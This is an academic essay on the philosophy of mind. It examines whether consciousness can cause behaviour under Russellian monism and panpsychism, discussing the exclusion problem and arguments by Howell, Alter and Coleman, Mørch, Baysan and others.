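- **Reductive.** Consciousness is identical with a structure of causal relations among physical mechanisms, such as groups of neurons.
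- **Non-reductive.** Consciousness is not identical with that structure, but it depends on the physical world, which is causally closed.
- **Non-physicalist.** Consciousness is more fundamental than the mechanisms that go with it, and the physical world need not be closed.

Owen concludes that exclusion seriously threatens the first two versions. Even if consciousness is identical with a causal structure, the mechanisms seem to do the causing. If it is not identical, closure leaves it with nothing to cause. Overdetermination does not help, because if the physical cause is sufficient, nobody could tell that consciousness was contributing. Owen thinks only the third version avoids the problem, because it denies closure, and he considers the empirical case for closure weak. Some of the theory's defenders also argue for "causal emergence", on which a whole can have more causal power than its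 parts.

The third version faces Kim's pairing problem. If consciousness is not spatial, something other than location must connect a person's thirst with her own arm. Owen takes an answer from Thomas Aquinas, who thought the soul makes a body's matter into a single living body. On the corresponding view, consciousness grounds its physical substrate. Her thirst moves her arm and not her neighbour's because the brain that controls her arm depends on her consciousness for its existence.

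Mørch's view does not fit neatly into any of the three versions. She agrees with the non-physicalist that the parts of a conscious brain depend on a conscious whole. But her whole is in space, where its particles are, so she doesn't need Aquinas's account to explain how it is paired with a particular arm. Nor does she have to deny closure in the broad sense, because on her view consciousness is what has the causal structure, rather than being identical with it or acting on it from outside. Owen's objection that the mechanisms produce all the effects therefore doesn't apply to her view, unless the mechanisms could produce them with no experience underlying them.

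## Does experience cause anything because of how it feels?

Constitutive panpsychists and fusionists both explain a thirsty person's reaching by saying that experience plays physical roles, such as that of charge. But experience might play these roles for some reason other than how it feels. An electron's experience might make it repel other electrons, but not because of what the experience is like, just as the soprano's note broke the glass, but not because of what the note meant. Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, argues that if Russellian panpsychism were true, experience would be a cause, but how it feels would have no more effect than epiphenomenalists think it has.

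### Three worlds

Howell imagines that the quiddities include two simple experiences, phenomenal redness (R) and phenomenal greenness (G). These are only stand-ins, since nobody supposes that electrons see colours. He then compares three possible worlds that have different laws:

| World | Role of R | Role of G |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Negative charge | Not specified |
| w2 | A role associated with spin | Negative charge |
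| w3 | Negative charge | Negative charge |

R feels the same in w1 and w2 but does different things. In w3, R and G feel different but do the same thing. Howell concludes that what makes two properties feel alike cannot be what makes them act alike. A property such as R must therefore have two aspects, and he uses them to restate the exclusion argument:

1. A property such as R has two distinct and separable aspects. One accounts for its resemblance to other properties in feel, and the other for its resemblance to them in causal profile.
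2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient cause in virtue of the second aspect.
3. Therefore, the first aspect makes no causal contribution of its own to the physical world.

The usual Russellian replies to the exclusion argument don't answer this version. Russellians say that a disposition does not compete with its quiddity, either because the quiddity underlies the disposition or because the two are one property. Howell can accept that and still ask which aspect of the quiddity is responsible for the effect. He thinks its phenomenal character is as clearly irrelevant as a brick's redness is when the brick breaks a window.

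A Russellian might protest that R is a simple property with no aspects to separate. Howell replies that nobody can just stipulate this while using R to explain two kinds of resemblance that vary independently. He also considers the objection that Barack Obama had the powers of the US presidency even though Mitt Romney might have had them instead. Howell agrees, but says Obama did not have them simply in virtue of being Obama, since he would still have been Obama if he had lost the election. In the same way, R may have the powers of charge without having them in virtue of how it feels.

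Howell's argument depends on the assumption that if R plays different roles in two worlds, something about R must differ between them. One could deny this and say that R simply plays one role in the first world and another in the second. Howell thinks Russellians can't say this, because they posit quiddities on the grounds that nothing can be fragile, or charged, unless something about it makes it so. If nothing about R makes it play the charge role, they have no clear reason to deny that an electron could be charged without having any quiddity at all.

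This is a good point against Russellians who argue for quiddities in that way. But when Russell complained that things would merely be "each others' washing", he meant that a structure of relations needs something to relate, not that every disposition needs an explanation. A panpsychist who posits quiddities for Russell's reason can say that the laws of nature determine which quiddity plays which role.

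### The silenced gun again

Howell and Bruentrup both compare the dispute to the older one about Davidson's view of events. Bruentrup applies Davidson's view to constitutive panpsychism and to his own version, and finds that it fails for both. A constitutive panpsychist could say that an event with a different quiddity would be a different event with a different effect, but Davidson said the same about the loudness of Sosa's gunshot, which was irrelevant to the shot's effect.

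Bruentrup asks us to imagine a world in which properties without any experience carry the same network of causes and effects. Something else does the causing there, but the laws are the same. He concludes that experiential quiddities carry causal relations without determining them, unless the nature of a thing fixes how it acts. He puts the difficulty as an argument in which "physical" has its narrow sense:

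1. The physical facts do not logically fix the facts about experience.
2. The physical facts do logically fix the facts about causal relations.
3. Therefore, facts about experience are not part of what constitutes causal relations.

A Russellian should reject the second premise. The narrowly physical facts fix the pattern of causes and effects, for example that negatively charged things repel one another, but not which properties stand in that pattern. If R plays the charge role, then R makes electrons repel one another, and physicists' descriptions leave out this causal fact.

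The loudness of a shot is also a poor comparison for a quiddity. A silencer removes the loudness and leaves the bullet, which explains the death by itself. If we could remove R from an electron, the Russellian would expect the electron to stop repelling others unless something else took R's place. A petrol engine is a better comparison. Electric cars run without combustion, but that doesn't show that combustion is as idle in a petrol car as the paint is. Howell and the Russellian disagree about whether R's feel is idle like the paint or contributes to the effect like the combustion.

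Bruentrup mentions another possible solution, in which experiences cause other experiences. In a grid of cells, for example, there might be a law that five adjacent cells with the quality "hot" produce the quality "pain" in some cells at the next step. But if these changes never affect which cells are on or off, they form a separate series of events, similar to the mental series that runs parallel to the physical one in Leibniz's philosophy. Thirst could then cause a wish for water, but neither would cause an arm to move.

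### From particles to people

So far the argument concerns particles. Howell extends it to people by arguing that if the feel of microexperiences has no effects, then neither does the feel of anything they compose, unless new causal powers emerge. A person's thirst can inherit only the kind of causal relevance that her microexperiences have. If they move her arm, but not because of how they feel, then the same is true of her thirst. Baysan, by contrast, doubts that human experience would inherit causal relevance even if microexperiences were fully effective.

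New causal powers could allow the feel of thirst to make a difference to what happens. But Howell thinks such powers would violate causal closure and involve downward causation, and he accepts the standard arguments against both. He adds that his main point survives even if those arguments fail. If emergent powers are acceptable, then emergentists, including emergent dualists, never had a serious problem with mental causation, and mental causation gives no reason to prefer the Russellian view. A constitutive panpsychist who accepted emergent powers would also be adopting what her view was meant to do without.

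The first step, that only emergent powers could give the feel of thirst a causal role, is not quite true by definition, though Howell regards it as such. Chalmers allows the arrangement of microexperiences, as well as their individual feel, to help ground macroexperience. Thirst may feel as it does partly because of that arrangement, and the arrangement of what is in a brain certainly affects what the person does. But a structural zombie would have the same arrangement and would reach for the glass in the same way. So appealing to the arrangement would give a causal role to the structure of the feeling, but not to what distinguishes the thirsty person from the zombie.

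Panpsychists still face the argument if they retreat to panprotopsychism. Howell repeats it with "proto-red" and "proto-pain", which could exchange roles just as R and G do.

### Possible under which laws?

In *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, Alter and Coleman (2019) reply that the argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "possible". Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case in the widest sense, even under different laws of nature. It is nomologically possible if it could have been the case under the actual laws. A stone that rises when released is metaphysically possible but, in ordinary conditions, not nomologically possible.

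If w1 is the actual world and w2 is only metaphysically possible, then w2 is little evidence about what R does in w1. Causal laws could arguably have been different, so that striking a match had no tendency to light it, but nobody concludes from this that striking matches doesn't light them. In w1, R makes electrons repel one another because the laws connect R with the charge role. Other laws would have connected G with that role, but this doesn't make R causally idle under the actual laws.

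If w2 is instead nomologically possible, then the actual laws would allow either R or G to play the charge role, and Alter and Coleman grant that it would be plausible to call both idle. But they think Russellians should deny that w2 is nomologically possible. On the Russellian view, the laws of nature include laws about which quiddity plays which role, and a world in which G replaces R breaks one of them.

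The brick is therefore a poor analogy. Its redness is irrelevant because, under the actual laws, a yellow brick would have broken the window too. (Alter and Coleman note that redness would matter if someone were disposed to throw all and only the red bricks.) If the actual laws let only R play the charge role, then under those laws no other property could have taken R's place in producing the effect.

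Alter and Coleman set the possibility that the actual world is like w3 aside for another occasion, although it suits Howell's argument better. In w3, electrons with R and electrons with G behave alike under one set of laws, so the difference in feel does not affect what they do, just as with the bricks. A Russellian can deny that our world is like this, though no experiment could settle the matter. She could also say that R and G share a felt quality, as scarlet and crimson are both red, and that they play the charge role because of it. Similarly, Yablo's pigeon pecks at both scarlet and crimson patches because they are red.

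Hashemi (2024), in *A Panpsychist Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, objects that Alter and Coleman have changed Howell's example, since Howell's worlds are physically indiscernible and theirs differ in what causes what. This isn't quite fair, because in one of the cases Alter and Coleman rely on, G has exactly the same physical effects in w2 as R has in w1. Hashemi's better objection is that even if a law about quiddities differs between the two worlds, the difference doesn't affect how anything behaves, so it is natural to wonder what the feel contributes. But if a different cause would have had the same effect under different laws, it doesn't follow that the actual cause did nothing.

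I think Alter and Coleman have shown that the mere possibility of a swap does not imply that what could be swapped is idle. But they have not given a reason to think that R's feel suits it to its role. The laws they appeal to are part of the Russellian's hypothesis, and they admit in a note that contingent laws of this kind may look as arbitrary as the laws by which interactionists connect mind and body. Under other such laws, the quiddities in the thirsty person's brain might have made up a feeling of delight, and she would still have reached for the glass and said "I'm thirsty". If she thinks that it makes sense to drink because of how thirst feels, their reply does not explain why she is right.

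William Robinson reached a conclusion like Howell's in a 2018 paper. By Alter and Coleman's account, he too argues that, on the Russellian view, consciousness has no physical effects because quiddities are contingently connected to physical roles. They think their reply to Howell works equally well against Robinson, and complain that he does not clearly separate this argument from doubts about whether macroexperience can inherit causal relevance.

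Howell and Robinson would draw different lessons from the conclusion they share. Howell finds epiphenomenalism unbelievable, so he would object to a view that leads to it. Robinson defends epiphenomenalism. According to the *Précis of William S. Robinson's Epiphenomenal Mind*, he holds that sensations, beliefs and pleasures all depend on the brain but have no effect on the brain or behaviour, though his reasons differ in each case. To someone with his outlook, the argument would show that Russellians are no better off than he is, which is less damaging.

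It would still leave Russellians with an epiphenomenalist's problems. One is the paradox of phenomenal judgment, which arises because what people believe and say about their experiences seems to have a complete explanation that does not mention the experiences. *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?* argues against replies by Chalmers and Seager on the Russellian's behalf. If R's feel has no bearing on what R does, the paradox would return. The thirsty person's experience would help to produce the words "I'm thirsty", but the words would be no guide to what the experience was like.

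### Feelings that bring their powers with them

Howell accepts that necessitarian Russellian monism might escape his argument. On this view, R has the powers of charge by its nature, so w2 is impossible in every sense, and the feel and the powers cannot compete.

Alter and Coleman point out that if feel necessitates powers, w2 is impossible, but w3, where G has the same powers as R, is still possible. So is a world in which charge has no quiddity. They conclude that a complete answer to Howell requires necessity in both directions, so that the same feel always comes with the same powers and vice versa.

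A Russellian may not need both connections. A key opens a lock because of its shape, even if a hairpin could open the same lock. If R has its powers because of how it feels, it shouldn't matter that something else could have them for another reason. The connection from feel to powers seems to be enough, which matters for the zombie argument.

Nobody knows what an electron's experience is like, so it is hard to say whether that experience has its powers by nature. Mørch (2019), in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, starts instead from human experience and from David Hume's doubts about causation. Hume held that if we perceived a necessary connection between a cause and its effect, we could not conceive of the cause without the effect. He thought we can always conceive of the one without the other. Even when someone wills her arm to move, we can conceive of the arm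 staying still with nothing interfering.

Mørch agrees with Hume about willing, but thinks he overlooked the connection between motives and the will. If someone is in strong pain and has no reason to put up with it, it is hard to conceive of her not even trying to avoid it. Mørch concludes that pain, because of what it is like, makes people try to avoid it, while pleasure makes them try to pursue it. Other philosophers call this the phenomenal powers view.

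The claim is that pain produces the effort only if nothing interferes. A patient who wants to keep her teeth, for example, will sit still for the dentist. The claim also covers only efforts, which are mental events. Thirst, being unpleasant, would by its nature make a person try to relieve it, but whether she manages to pick up the glass also depends on her nerves and muscles.

One might object that a feeling merely represents a power, as a visual experience represents an apple's size, and that the power, like the size, might not be mental. Mørch replies that pain and pleasure affect the will because of how they feel. A pain that nobody felt, if there could be one, would not affect it in the same direct way. This directly addresses Howell's challenge, because the power Mørch describes belongs to the aspect of pain that Howell thinks causes nothing.

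Another argument comes from natural selection. Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* begins with a question that William James and others put to epiphenomenalists: why do suffocation, hunger and burning hurt, while eating and breathing feel good? If feelings had no effects, creatures that enjoyed being burned would have survived just as well as those that hated it, so long as they pulled away. But saying that feelings have effects doesn't explain much if any feeling could have had any effect, because evolution might then have produced creatures that agony drew towards food. The match between feeling and behaviour is less surprising if pain could only ever have made creatures try to get away.

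The most obvious counterexample is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say they feel pain but do not mind it or try to avoid it. A defender can answer that their pain lacks the unpleasantness that makes people try to avoid ordinary pain. This may be right, but the view then risks becoming trivial. If nothing counts as unpleasant unless it makes people try to avoid it, then unpleasantness and avoidance are connected by definition, and we learn nothing about what the feeling does.

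It is also a long way from pain to electrons. Mørch makes the transition with a general argument for panpsychism:

1. All physical things have causal powers.
2. The only causal powers whose nature we can positively conceive of are mental.
3. We can positively conceive of the nature of physical things' powers.
4. Therefore, all physical things have mental properties.

She calls all three premises highly controversial but defensible. Schopenhauer had reasoned similarly. Spinoza had said that a stone flying through the air would, if conscious, believe that it flew of its own will, and Schopenhauer added that the stone would be right.

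Someone could accept the first two premises but reject the third because physical things have powers whose nature we cannot know. Mørch replies that we should not give up an adequate theory just because there may be a truth that nobody can grasp, just as we should not give up general relativity for that reason. But this reply assumes that panpsychism is an adequate theory of what electrons do, which is the point in dispute. Pain makes avoidance intelligible, but nothing we know of makes repulsion intelligible in the same way.

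For a Russellian, these powers also have to be quiddities, but philosophers often treat categorical and dispositional properties as opposites. Mørch suggests that the two kinds are identical, as C. B. Martin, John Heil and Galen Strawson have argued. Every property would then be both a way of being and a power to act. If that is true of R, then its feel and its power are the same, and Howell was wrong to treat them as separable.

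### Can a necessitarian still use the zombie argument?

Howell thinks that necessitarian Russellian monism is coherent but that nobody has a good reason to hold it. People become Russellians because they can conceive of zombies and infer that zombies are possible. An older argument, which goes back to Descartes, says that experience can exist without anything physical because we can conceive of it doing so. A necessitarian has to reject this second argument, since she thinks that feelings necessarily bring physical dispositions with them. She then has to explain why conceivability shows possibility in the first argument but not in the second.

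Howell thinks the necessitarian can explain the apparent conceivability of experience without physical dispositions in two ways, and that a physicalist can use either one to defend physicalism. If the necessitarian says that such experience only seems conceivable, a physicalist can say the same about zombies. If the necessitarian says that it is conceivable but impossible, she accepts that some things are impossible even though we can conceive of them, and a physicalist can claim that a brain like ours without experience is one of them.

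Alter and Coleman defend the version on which quiddities and physical dispositions necessitate each other. Even structural zombies are then impossible, because anything with the same physical dispositions as a person must have the same quiddities. They answer that a Russellian need not say that zombies are possible without qualification, only that they would be possible *if* no quiddities constituted consciousness. This conditional claim still threatens traditional physicalism, which holds that the physical dispositions guarantee consciousness by themselves.

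They also explain why zombies might seem conceivable when they are not. To judge whether a zombie world makes sense, we would have to understand the microexperiences it is supposed to lack, and we know next to nothing about them. Perhaps someone who understood them would find a zombie as absurd as a round square. A traditional physicalist cannot use this explanation, because she does not believe in such hidden properties.

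Alter and Coleman concede part of Howell's charge. They agree it isn't clear that Russellians have any special reason to believe in necessities that are conceivably false, so Russellians should deny that zombies are really conceivable. They also admit that appealing to ignorance weakens the Russellian promise of a more fruitful way to investigate consciousness, because the appeal relies on what we would see if we knew more.

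A Russellian who accepts only the connection from feel to powers is in a better position than this exchange suggests. She can agree that structural zombies are possible, because something other than experience might have had the powers of charge. She still has to answer Descartes's argument, but the appeal to ignorance seems quite reasonable there. Nobody has a clear enough idea of an electron's experience to be confident that it could exist without making the electron do anything. Pain is more familiar, but if Mørch is right, we find it hard to separate the feeling of pain from the effort.

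### One property, two descriptions

Hashemi prefers to avoid the dispute by denying that R has separable parts. On his dual-aspect view, there is one kind of property, and its mental and physical aspects are two true ways to conceive and describe it. He compares it to the drawing that one can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The drawing has no duck part that one could remove while leaving the rabbit.

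On this view, worlds such as w2, where the two aspects are separated, are impossible by definition. Hashemi adds that neither aspect causes anything, because only the whole property has effects. He also thinks his view is compatible with contingent laws of nature, under which the same property could have had different effects. In the abstract of the talk *On Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, Montessori defends a similar strategy, on which Russellians can account for mental causation as long as they strictly insist on monism.

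Howell's question is a problem for the proposal. If neither aspect causes anything, the thirsty person does not reach *because of* how thirst feels, and Hashemi seems to be repeating Davidson's reply at the level of properties. Sosa would ask whether the property moves her arm in virtue of its felt character, and Hashemi's only answer is that this is the wrong question.

Contingent laws make the difficulty worse. The same lines on the paper fix both the duck and the rabbit, so the drawing cannot contain one without the other. But if a property could feel the same and have different effects in another world, then its feel does not fix what it does, which is what Howell inferred from comparing R in w1 with R in w2. The dual-aspect view answers him only if the feel and the powers go together necessarily. Hashemi also accepts a version on which they do, and says that zombies are then impossible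 but still conceivable, because we can think of the property under one description without the other. Many physicalists say the same about brain states, so Howell's complaint about borrowed replies seems justified here.

### Emergent and fused experience

The same objection applies more directly to emergent panpsychists, because it can be made without Howell's step from particles to people. In another possible world, the laws of emergence might produce an itch where ours produce thirst, and give the itch all the powers that thirst has here. A person would then reach for a glass and drink because she itched. If swapping R and G shows that the feel of microexperience has no causal effect, this swap shows the same about the feel of emergent thirst. Bruentrup concedes much the same point when he admits that Sosa's objection applies to his own view.

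The replies are also available to people who are not constitutive panpsychists, or not panpsychists at all. An emergentist who rejects causal closure can say that such an exchange is possible only under other laws, and that under the actual laws thirst, not an itch, moves the arm. Property dualists can say this too. Howell himself says in a note that necessary connections between experience and the physical would help property dualists avoid epiphenomenalism, since it is hard to see how two properties could compete if each necessitates the other.

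The phenomenal powers view may even suit emergentists better than constitutive panpsychists. Mørch's evidence comes from human pain and effort, and an emergentist can take it at face value because she thinks the pain itself has the power. A constitutive panpsychist has to add that this power consists in the powers of countless microexperiences, which individually only push and pull particles. She needs these pushes and pulls to add up to the effort to avoid pain that its feel leads us to expect. If pain consists in the microexperiences, its powers cannot diverge from theirs, but that doesn't explain why their powers should add up to avoidance. The emergentist avoids this difficulty by giving pain a power that the particles lack, though she must then deny, as emergentists usually must, that the micro level is causally closed.

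Howell's third world, w3, threatens fusionists most. On the version of their view without new behaviour, a microexperience and the much richer experience that replaces it play the same role under the actual laws, as R and G do in w3. The fusionist therefore cannot reply that this happens only in worlds with other laws. She might say that the ion's part of the person's experience keeps whatever felt quality gave the old microexperience its power. If it does not, and powers depend on feel, then ions in a conscious brain should move differently from ions elsewhere.

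## Can a whole inherit causal power from its parts?

Even if Howell is wrong and the microexperiences of particles cause things because of how they feel, it doesn't follow that the thirsty person's thirst does too. On Chalmers's account of the constitutive view, her thirst inherits causal relevance from the microexperiences that ground it. Baysan argues that this step either fails or works just as well for dualists, so panpsychists have no advantage in explaining mental causation.

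### A dilemma about exclusion

Baysan challenges the argument that we should prefer panpsychism because dualists cannot explain how feelings affect behaviour. This argument depends on both closure and exclusion. An interactionist could say that thirst moves the arm if closure were false, and a dualist could say that the thirst and the brain state are each sufficient to move it if exclusion were false.

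But these principles also cause trouble for Russellian panpsychists. If microexperiences underlie all physical dispositions, then every physical event that has a cause seems to have a sufficient cause made of microexperiences. Baysan calls this "Panpsychist Closure". The person's thirst is not identical with the microexperiences in her brain, since panpsychists say that a particle's experience is very different from a human being's. By exclusion, her thirst does not move her arm, because the microexperiences are already sufficient to move it.

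A panpsychist who rejects exclusion can say that the thirst inherits its power from the microexperiences. Baysan replies that a dualist's thirst could then inherit power from the brain state and the psychophysical laws that produce it. The mention of laws shouldn't count against the dualist, because most Russellians need laws too. They think of quiddities as categorical, and a categorical property gives its bearer dispositions only with the help of laws. (Baysan sets aside the view that quiddities are powers by nature.)

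Baysan also uses a Russellian reply to Howell against the Russellians. Alter and Coleman argued that a contingent law connecting a quiddity with the charge role is enough to make the quiddity a cause. Baysan finds this plausible, but asks why contingent psychophysical laws shouldn't also be enough to make thirst a cause if dualism is true.

One might object that Howell's problem, which concerns a quiddity and the disposition it underlies, is different from the dualist's, which concerns a human feeling and its base in the brain. Baysan is willing to grant that the two need different solutions, because the panpsychist faces the dualist's problem too. On both views, thirst has a base in the brain, and if a merely lawful link to that base is too weak to give thirst causal power under dualism, it is also too weak under panpsychism. The panpsychist needs a stronger link, and the obvious candidate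 is constitution.

### Exempting causes that ground one another

Constitutive panpsychists can answer the dilemma by distinguishing between versions of the exclusion principle. They need one that counts against the dualist but allows a whole and its grounds to cause the same effect. There is a reason for this exemption that doesn't depend on panpsychism, so it isn't special pleading. Vaassen points out in *Dualism and Exclusion* that hurricanes and infections plainly cause things, and that an exclusion principle that implied otherwise would be a bad one.

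Vaassen proposes the weaker principle that if an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing that this cause *merely nomologically* necessitates also causes the effect. One thing merely nomologically necessitates another if the laws of nature guarantee the connection and no tighter relation holds between them. A relation is tighter the more we would have to change the world to have the first thing without the second. Like David Lewis, Vaassen measures such changes by the violations of actual laws ("miracles") they require and by how many particular facts they alter.

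In List and Stoljar's example, a lecturer lost a job because the university refused tenure. To keep the professors' negative vote but remove the university's decision, we would have to change how the university makes decisions. That would change other candidates' results and who gives the lectures, among other things. The vote and the decision are therefore tightly related, and both can be causes. Under dualism, a brain state and thirst are not tightly related in this way, because one small failure of a psychophysical law would separate them.

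On the constitutive view, there are two ways to remove the thirst. We could change what the neurons are doing, in which case the arm would probably stay still. Or we could keep the neurons as they are and replace the microexperiences with other quiddities, but that would presumably take a separate miracle for each of a vast number of particles, a much bigger departure from the actual world. So if the person had not been thirsty, her neurons would have behaved differently and she would not have reached.

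Vaassen explicitly counts grounding as a tight relation. His principle also requires less of two causes than Bennett's test does. This matters because Keaton and Polger objected in 2014 that many ordinary wholes still face exclusion under her test.

Baysan suggests that the dualist include the psychophysical laws in the base. The brain state and the laws together guarantee the thirst. But if closure is true, the brain state would have moved the arm even if those laws had failed, so the laws contribute nothing to the movement, though they help produce the thirst. Bennett notes that for a physicalist, by contrast, the same surroundings that make a nerve's firing painful also make it causally effective.

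A dualist might try changing the concept of causation instead. Some philosophers think a cause produces its effect by passing something on, such as energy, while others think the effect need only depend on the cause. Exclusion may seem persuasive only on the first view, where a second cause would pass on something the effect doesn't need. Bennett replies that both sides must distinguish a firing squad from ordinary cases in which an effect has two causes. A theory of causation can't draw that distinction by itself, because it depends on how the two causes are related.

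This breaks constitutive panpsychism's parity with the usual kind of dualism, but not with every kind. White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, argues that psychophysical laws are metaphysically necessary because properties have their dispositions essentially. If so, no miracle could separate the thirst from its base. Bennett doubts that such a dualism is coherent, but says anyone who can make sense of it and motivate it may use her reply. She adds that these dualists could not appeal to zombies, which would be impossible on their view.

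### From particles to behaviour

Baysan raises a further problem that remains even if microexperiences constitute the thirst. Microexperiences affect particles, but the debate about mental causation concerns behaviour, such as drinking. Unless an act of drinking is identical with some collection of microscopic events, it doesn't follow that the thirst causes the drinking.

The constitutive account requires only that the drinking consists in the microscopic events. Physiologists rely on the same idea, so the gap is hardly unique to panpsychism.

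Even so, a whole does not inherit every power of its parts. The particles in the person's brain set her arm in motion, and they make up the brain's weight as well as its electrical activity, but the weight did not make her reach. The weight depends on the particles' masses, which let the brain press down on a scale, while the electrical activity depends on their charges and positions, which let the brain contract a muscle.

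It therefore matters which microexperiences make up the thirst. If the thirst consisted only in those that play the mass role, it would have as little to do with her reaching as her brain's weight does. Panpsychists will expect it to consist in the microexperiences that underlie the brain's electrical activity, because what people feel varies with that activity. But a dualist can explain the same correlation by a law. To show that the thirst consists in these microexperiences, panpsychists would have to explain how they combine. The combination problem therefore affects both whether the thirst has causal powers and which ones it has.

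### Brute constitution and brute laws

Baysan thinks the appeal to constitution is no more satisfying than the dualist's appeal to laws. An emergentist dualist takes it as a basic fact that certain brain states produce thirst, and the panpsychist seems to do the same with the claim that certain microexperiences constitute thirst.

Constitutive panpsychists can reply that constitution is familiar, since bricks constitute houses and atoms constitute molecules. Baysan answers that laws are familiar too. Another reply is that constitution leaves no explanatory gap between microexperience and macroexperience. Baysan answers that laws leave no gap either, since deriving something from a law is a paradigm of explanation, even if the law itself has no further explanation. Each theory would then explain macroexperience by something that is itself unexplained, either constitution or a law.

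This argument conflates two comparisons. One is about exclusion, where the two theories differ. If microexperiences constitute the thirst, nothing could separate them, whether or not anyone can explain why. But a brute law linking the brain state to the thirst could fail, and the brain state would then occur without the thirst.

Baysan may be too generous to the panpsychist in the other comparison, which is about explanation. Scientists expect explanations to end somewhere, and fundamental laws are a natural place for them to end. Constitution is not, because once the bricks are in place, nobody needs a further principle to explain why there is a house. A brute case of constitution would be unlike houses and molecules, so the panpsychist could no longer cite them to support it. It would also resemble the brute necessity that Chalmers finds objectionable in materialism.

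Panpsychists therefore need a kind of constitution that they can explain, which means solving the combination problem. Baysan complains that they usually present matters in a misleading order, first claiming that panpsychism explains mental causation and then treating the combination problem as a separate difficulty. Chalmers's summary of his Hegelian argument follows this order, with the combination problem as a late antithesis. Baysan replies that panpsychism doesn't explain mental causation unless the combination problem is solved. Someone who sees a one in five chance that microexperiences constitute human experience should see at most a one in five chance that thirst inherits its causal powers from them.

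Baysan concludes that explaining mental causation is no reason to prefer panpsychism to dualism. This goes a little too far. Constitutive panpsychists still have to explain how microexperiences make up a feeling of thirst, but that explanation would also solve much of the problem of how thirst moves an arm. Discovering all the contingent laws that link brains with feelings would not help the dualist with the exclusion problem at all.

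### Does the higher level do anything?

Bruentrup objects to the idea of inheriting causal power. Heirs can use what they inherit, but he argues that the thirst has nothing to do, because the microexperiences have already done all the causal work and the higher level merely gets a "metaphysical free lunch". For the same reason, he doubts that the constitutive view leaves room for agency.

He has a point about the word "inherit", because the thirst does not take over a power from the particles and then use it separately. Bennett similarly concedes that physicalists cannot say that mental states have effects *independently* of physical states, and she thinks that they should stop wanting to. Constitutive panpsychists should likewise accept that the thirst has no effects independently of its microexperiences.

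But a thing can have effects without having them independently of its parts. A choir can fill a hall with sound even though it adds no voice to those of its singers. If Bruentrup's reasoning shows that thirst does nothing, it also shows that one billiard ball never knocks another into a pocket. He could accept this and reserve causal power for particles and emergent individuals, but he would then have to deny that infections make people ill, unless infections are also emergent individuals.

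The objection that the parts already do all the causing also assumes that a whole and its parts can't both cause the same effect. Bennett suggests that, even if causes pass something on to their effects, a whole and its parts might pass it on together rather than separately. Bruentrup himself allows that a higher level identical with the lower one would share its causal power, because nothing competes with itself. He also describes logical supervenience, the relation that constitutive panpsychists posit, as almost as strong as identity. He still worries that the whole depends on its parts but not the reverse, though this is equally true of a billiard ball and its parts.

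Perhaps people are not like billiard balls, though. We cannot coherently imagine all the particles of a rolling ball, arranged and moving just as they are, with no ball there, but panpsychist zombies do seem conceivable, as Bruentrup agrees. This gives us a reason to doubt that a mind is a whole of the same kind as a ball, though it doesn't show that wholes lack causal power.

Agency also seems to set people apart. We readily accept that a billiard ball owes all its effects to its particles, but a person takes *herself* to be reaching for the glass. The constitutive panpsychist can answer that her particles are not rival agents, since none of them wants water or knows where the glass is. Wanting water belongs to the whole person, much as being round belongs to the whole ball. If acting as a unit means that her wants make a difference to what her particles do together, then she can do so on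 the constitutive view, because her particles would have moved differently had she not been thirsty. But if it means contributing something that her particles' activity does not include, then nothing made up of parts in the ordinary way can do it. Bruentrup wants this further contribution, and the comparison with the billiard ball gives him no reason to change his mind.

A more troubling difference is that the panpsychist's parts are themselves subjects. A tenure committee can end a lecturer's job through its members, who each have a point of view, but hardly anyone thinks the committee itself feels anything. A whole made of subjects can therefore inherit causal power without being a subject. If a person were related to her particles as the committee is to its members, something in her head would move her arm without anyone feeling thirsty.

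### Kuznetsov's argument

For thirst to inherit causal power from its parts, it has to consist in something that nobody notices by introspection. Kuznetsov (2015) argues in *Constitutive panpsychism and the problem of mental causation* that this undermines Chalmers's case against physicalism, and therefore the foundation of constitutive panpsychism.

The argument depends on two-dimensional semantics, a theory of meaning that Chalmers uses to defend the zombie argument. On this theory, a term can have two "intensions", or ways of picking things out in possible worlds. The primary intension of "water" picks out, roughly, whatever clear, drinkable liquid fills a world's lakes if we suppose that world to be the actual one. Its secondary intension picks out H₂O in every world, because that is what the liquid in our lakes turned out to be. Because the two intensions differ, we can conceive of water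 that is not H₂O even though there could be no such thing. Chalmers thinks that both intensions of "consciousness" pick out the same feeling, because anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness. If so, what we can conceive about consciousness is a better guide to what is possible than what we can conceive about water.

Kuznetsov (2016), in *Argument against constitutive panpsychism*, sets out the reasoning in steps. It concerns "protophenomenal" properties, the kind that panprotopsychists posit:

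1. The zombie argument works only if the phenomenal feel is both the primary and the secondary intension of "consciousness".
2. A special combination of protophenomenal properties constitutes consciousness.
3. In every possible world, a replica of this combination brings consciousness with it.
4. So the combination is the secondary intension of "consciousness".
5. Protophenomenal properties are not phenomenal.
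6. So the secondary intension of "consciousness" is not the phenomenal feel.
7. Therefore, the zombie argument is unsound.

The second step involves mental causation. Kuznetsov takes Chalmers to posit constitution because it can transmit causal relevance from protophenomenal properties to consciousness. Positing constitution to explain how thirst has effects would then remove the main reason for rejecting physicalism. Kuznetsov concludes only that constitutive panpsychism needs "deep metaphysical clarifications", not that it is false.

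The fourth step does not follow from the third. If people are dancing and drinking at Bill's house, there must be a party there, but "party" doesn't mean that particular group of people dancing and drinking. In the same way, a combination of properties could guarantee consciousness without being what the word "consciousness" refers to.

The fifth step holds for panprotopsychists, but panpsychists deny that the basic properties are non-phenomenal. Kuznetsov rejects this option because it would make lawnmowers and dirty socks conscious. But panpsychism does not imply this, since conscious particles do not always make up a conscious whole.

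A related argument is harder to dismiss. According to *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, Chalmers's claim that the two intensions coincide implies that someone who reflects on an experience can discover its whole nature. If whatever constitutes an experience is part of its nature, a thirsty person who reflects on her thirst could discover any microexperiences that constitute it. But she does not discover a vast array of microexperiences. So they seem not to constitute her thirst, in which case her thirst cannot inherit their causal powers.

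As Roelofs notes, a lot depends on what "nature" means here. A party could have had different guests, so the actual guests are arguably not part of what it is to be a party, although their revelry constitutes it. The panpsychist might say that microexperiences likewise constitute the thirst without being part of what it is to be thirsty. But a physicalist could say the same about neurons, so the panpsychist has to explain why feelings can hide microexperiences but not neurons. She might say that microexperiences are at least the same sort of thing as thirst, but she would still have to explain how they constitute it.

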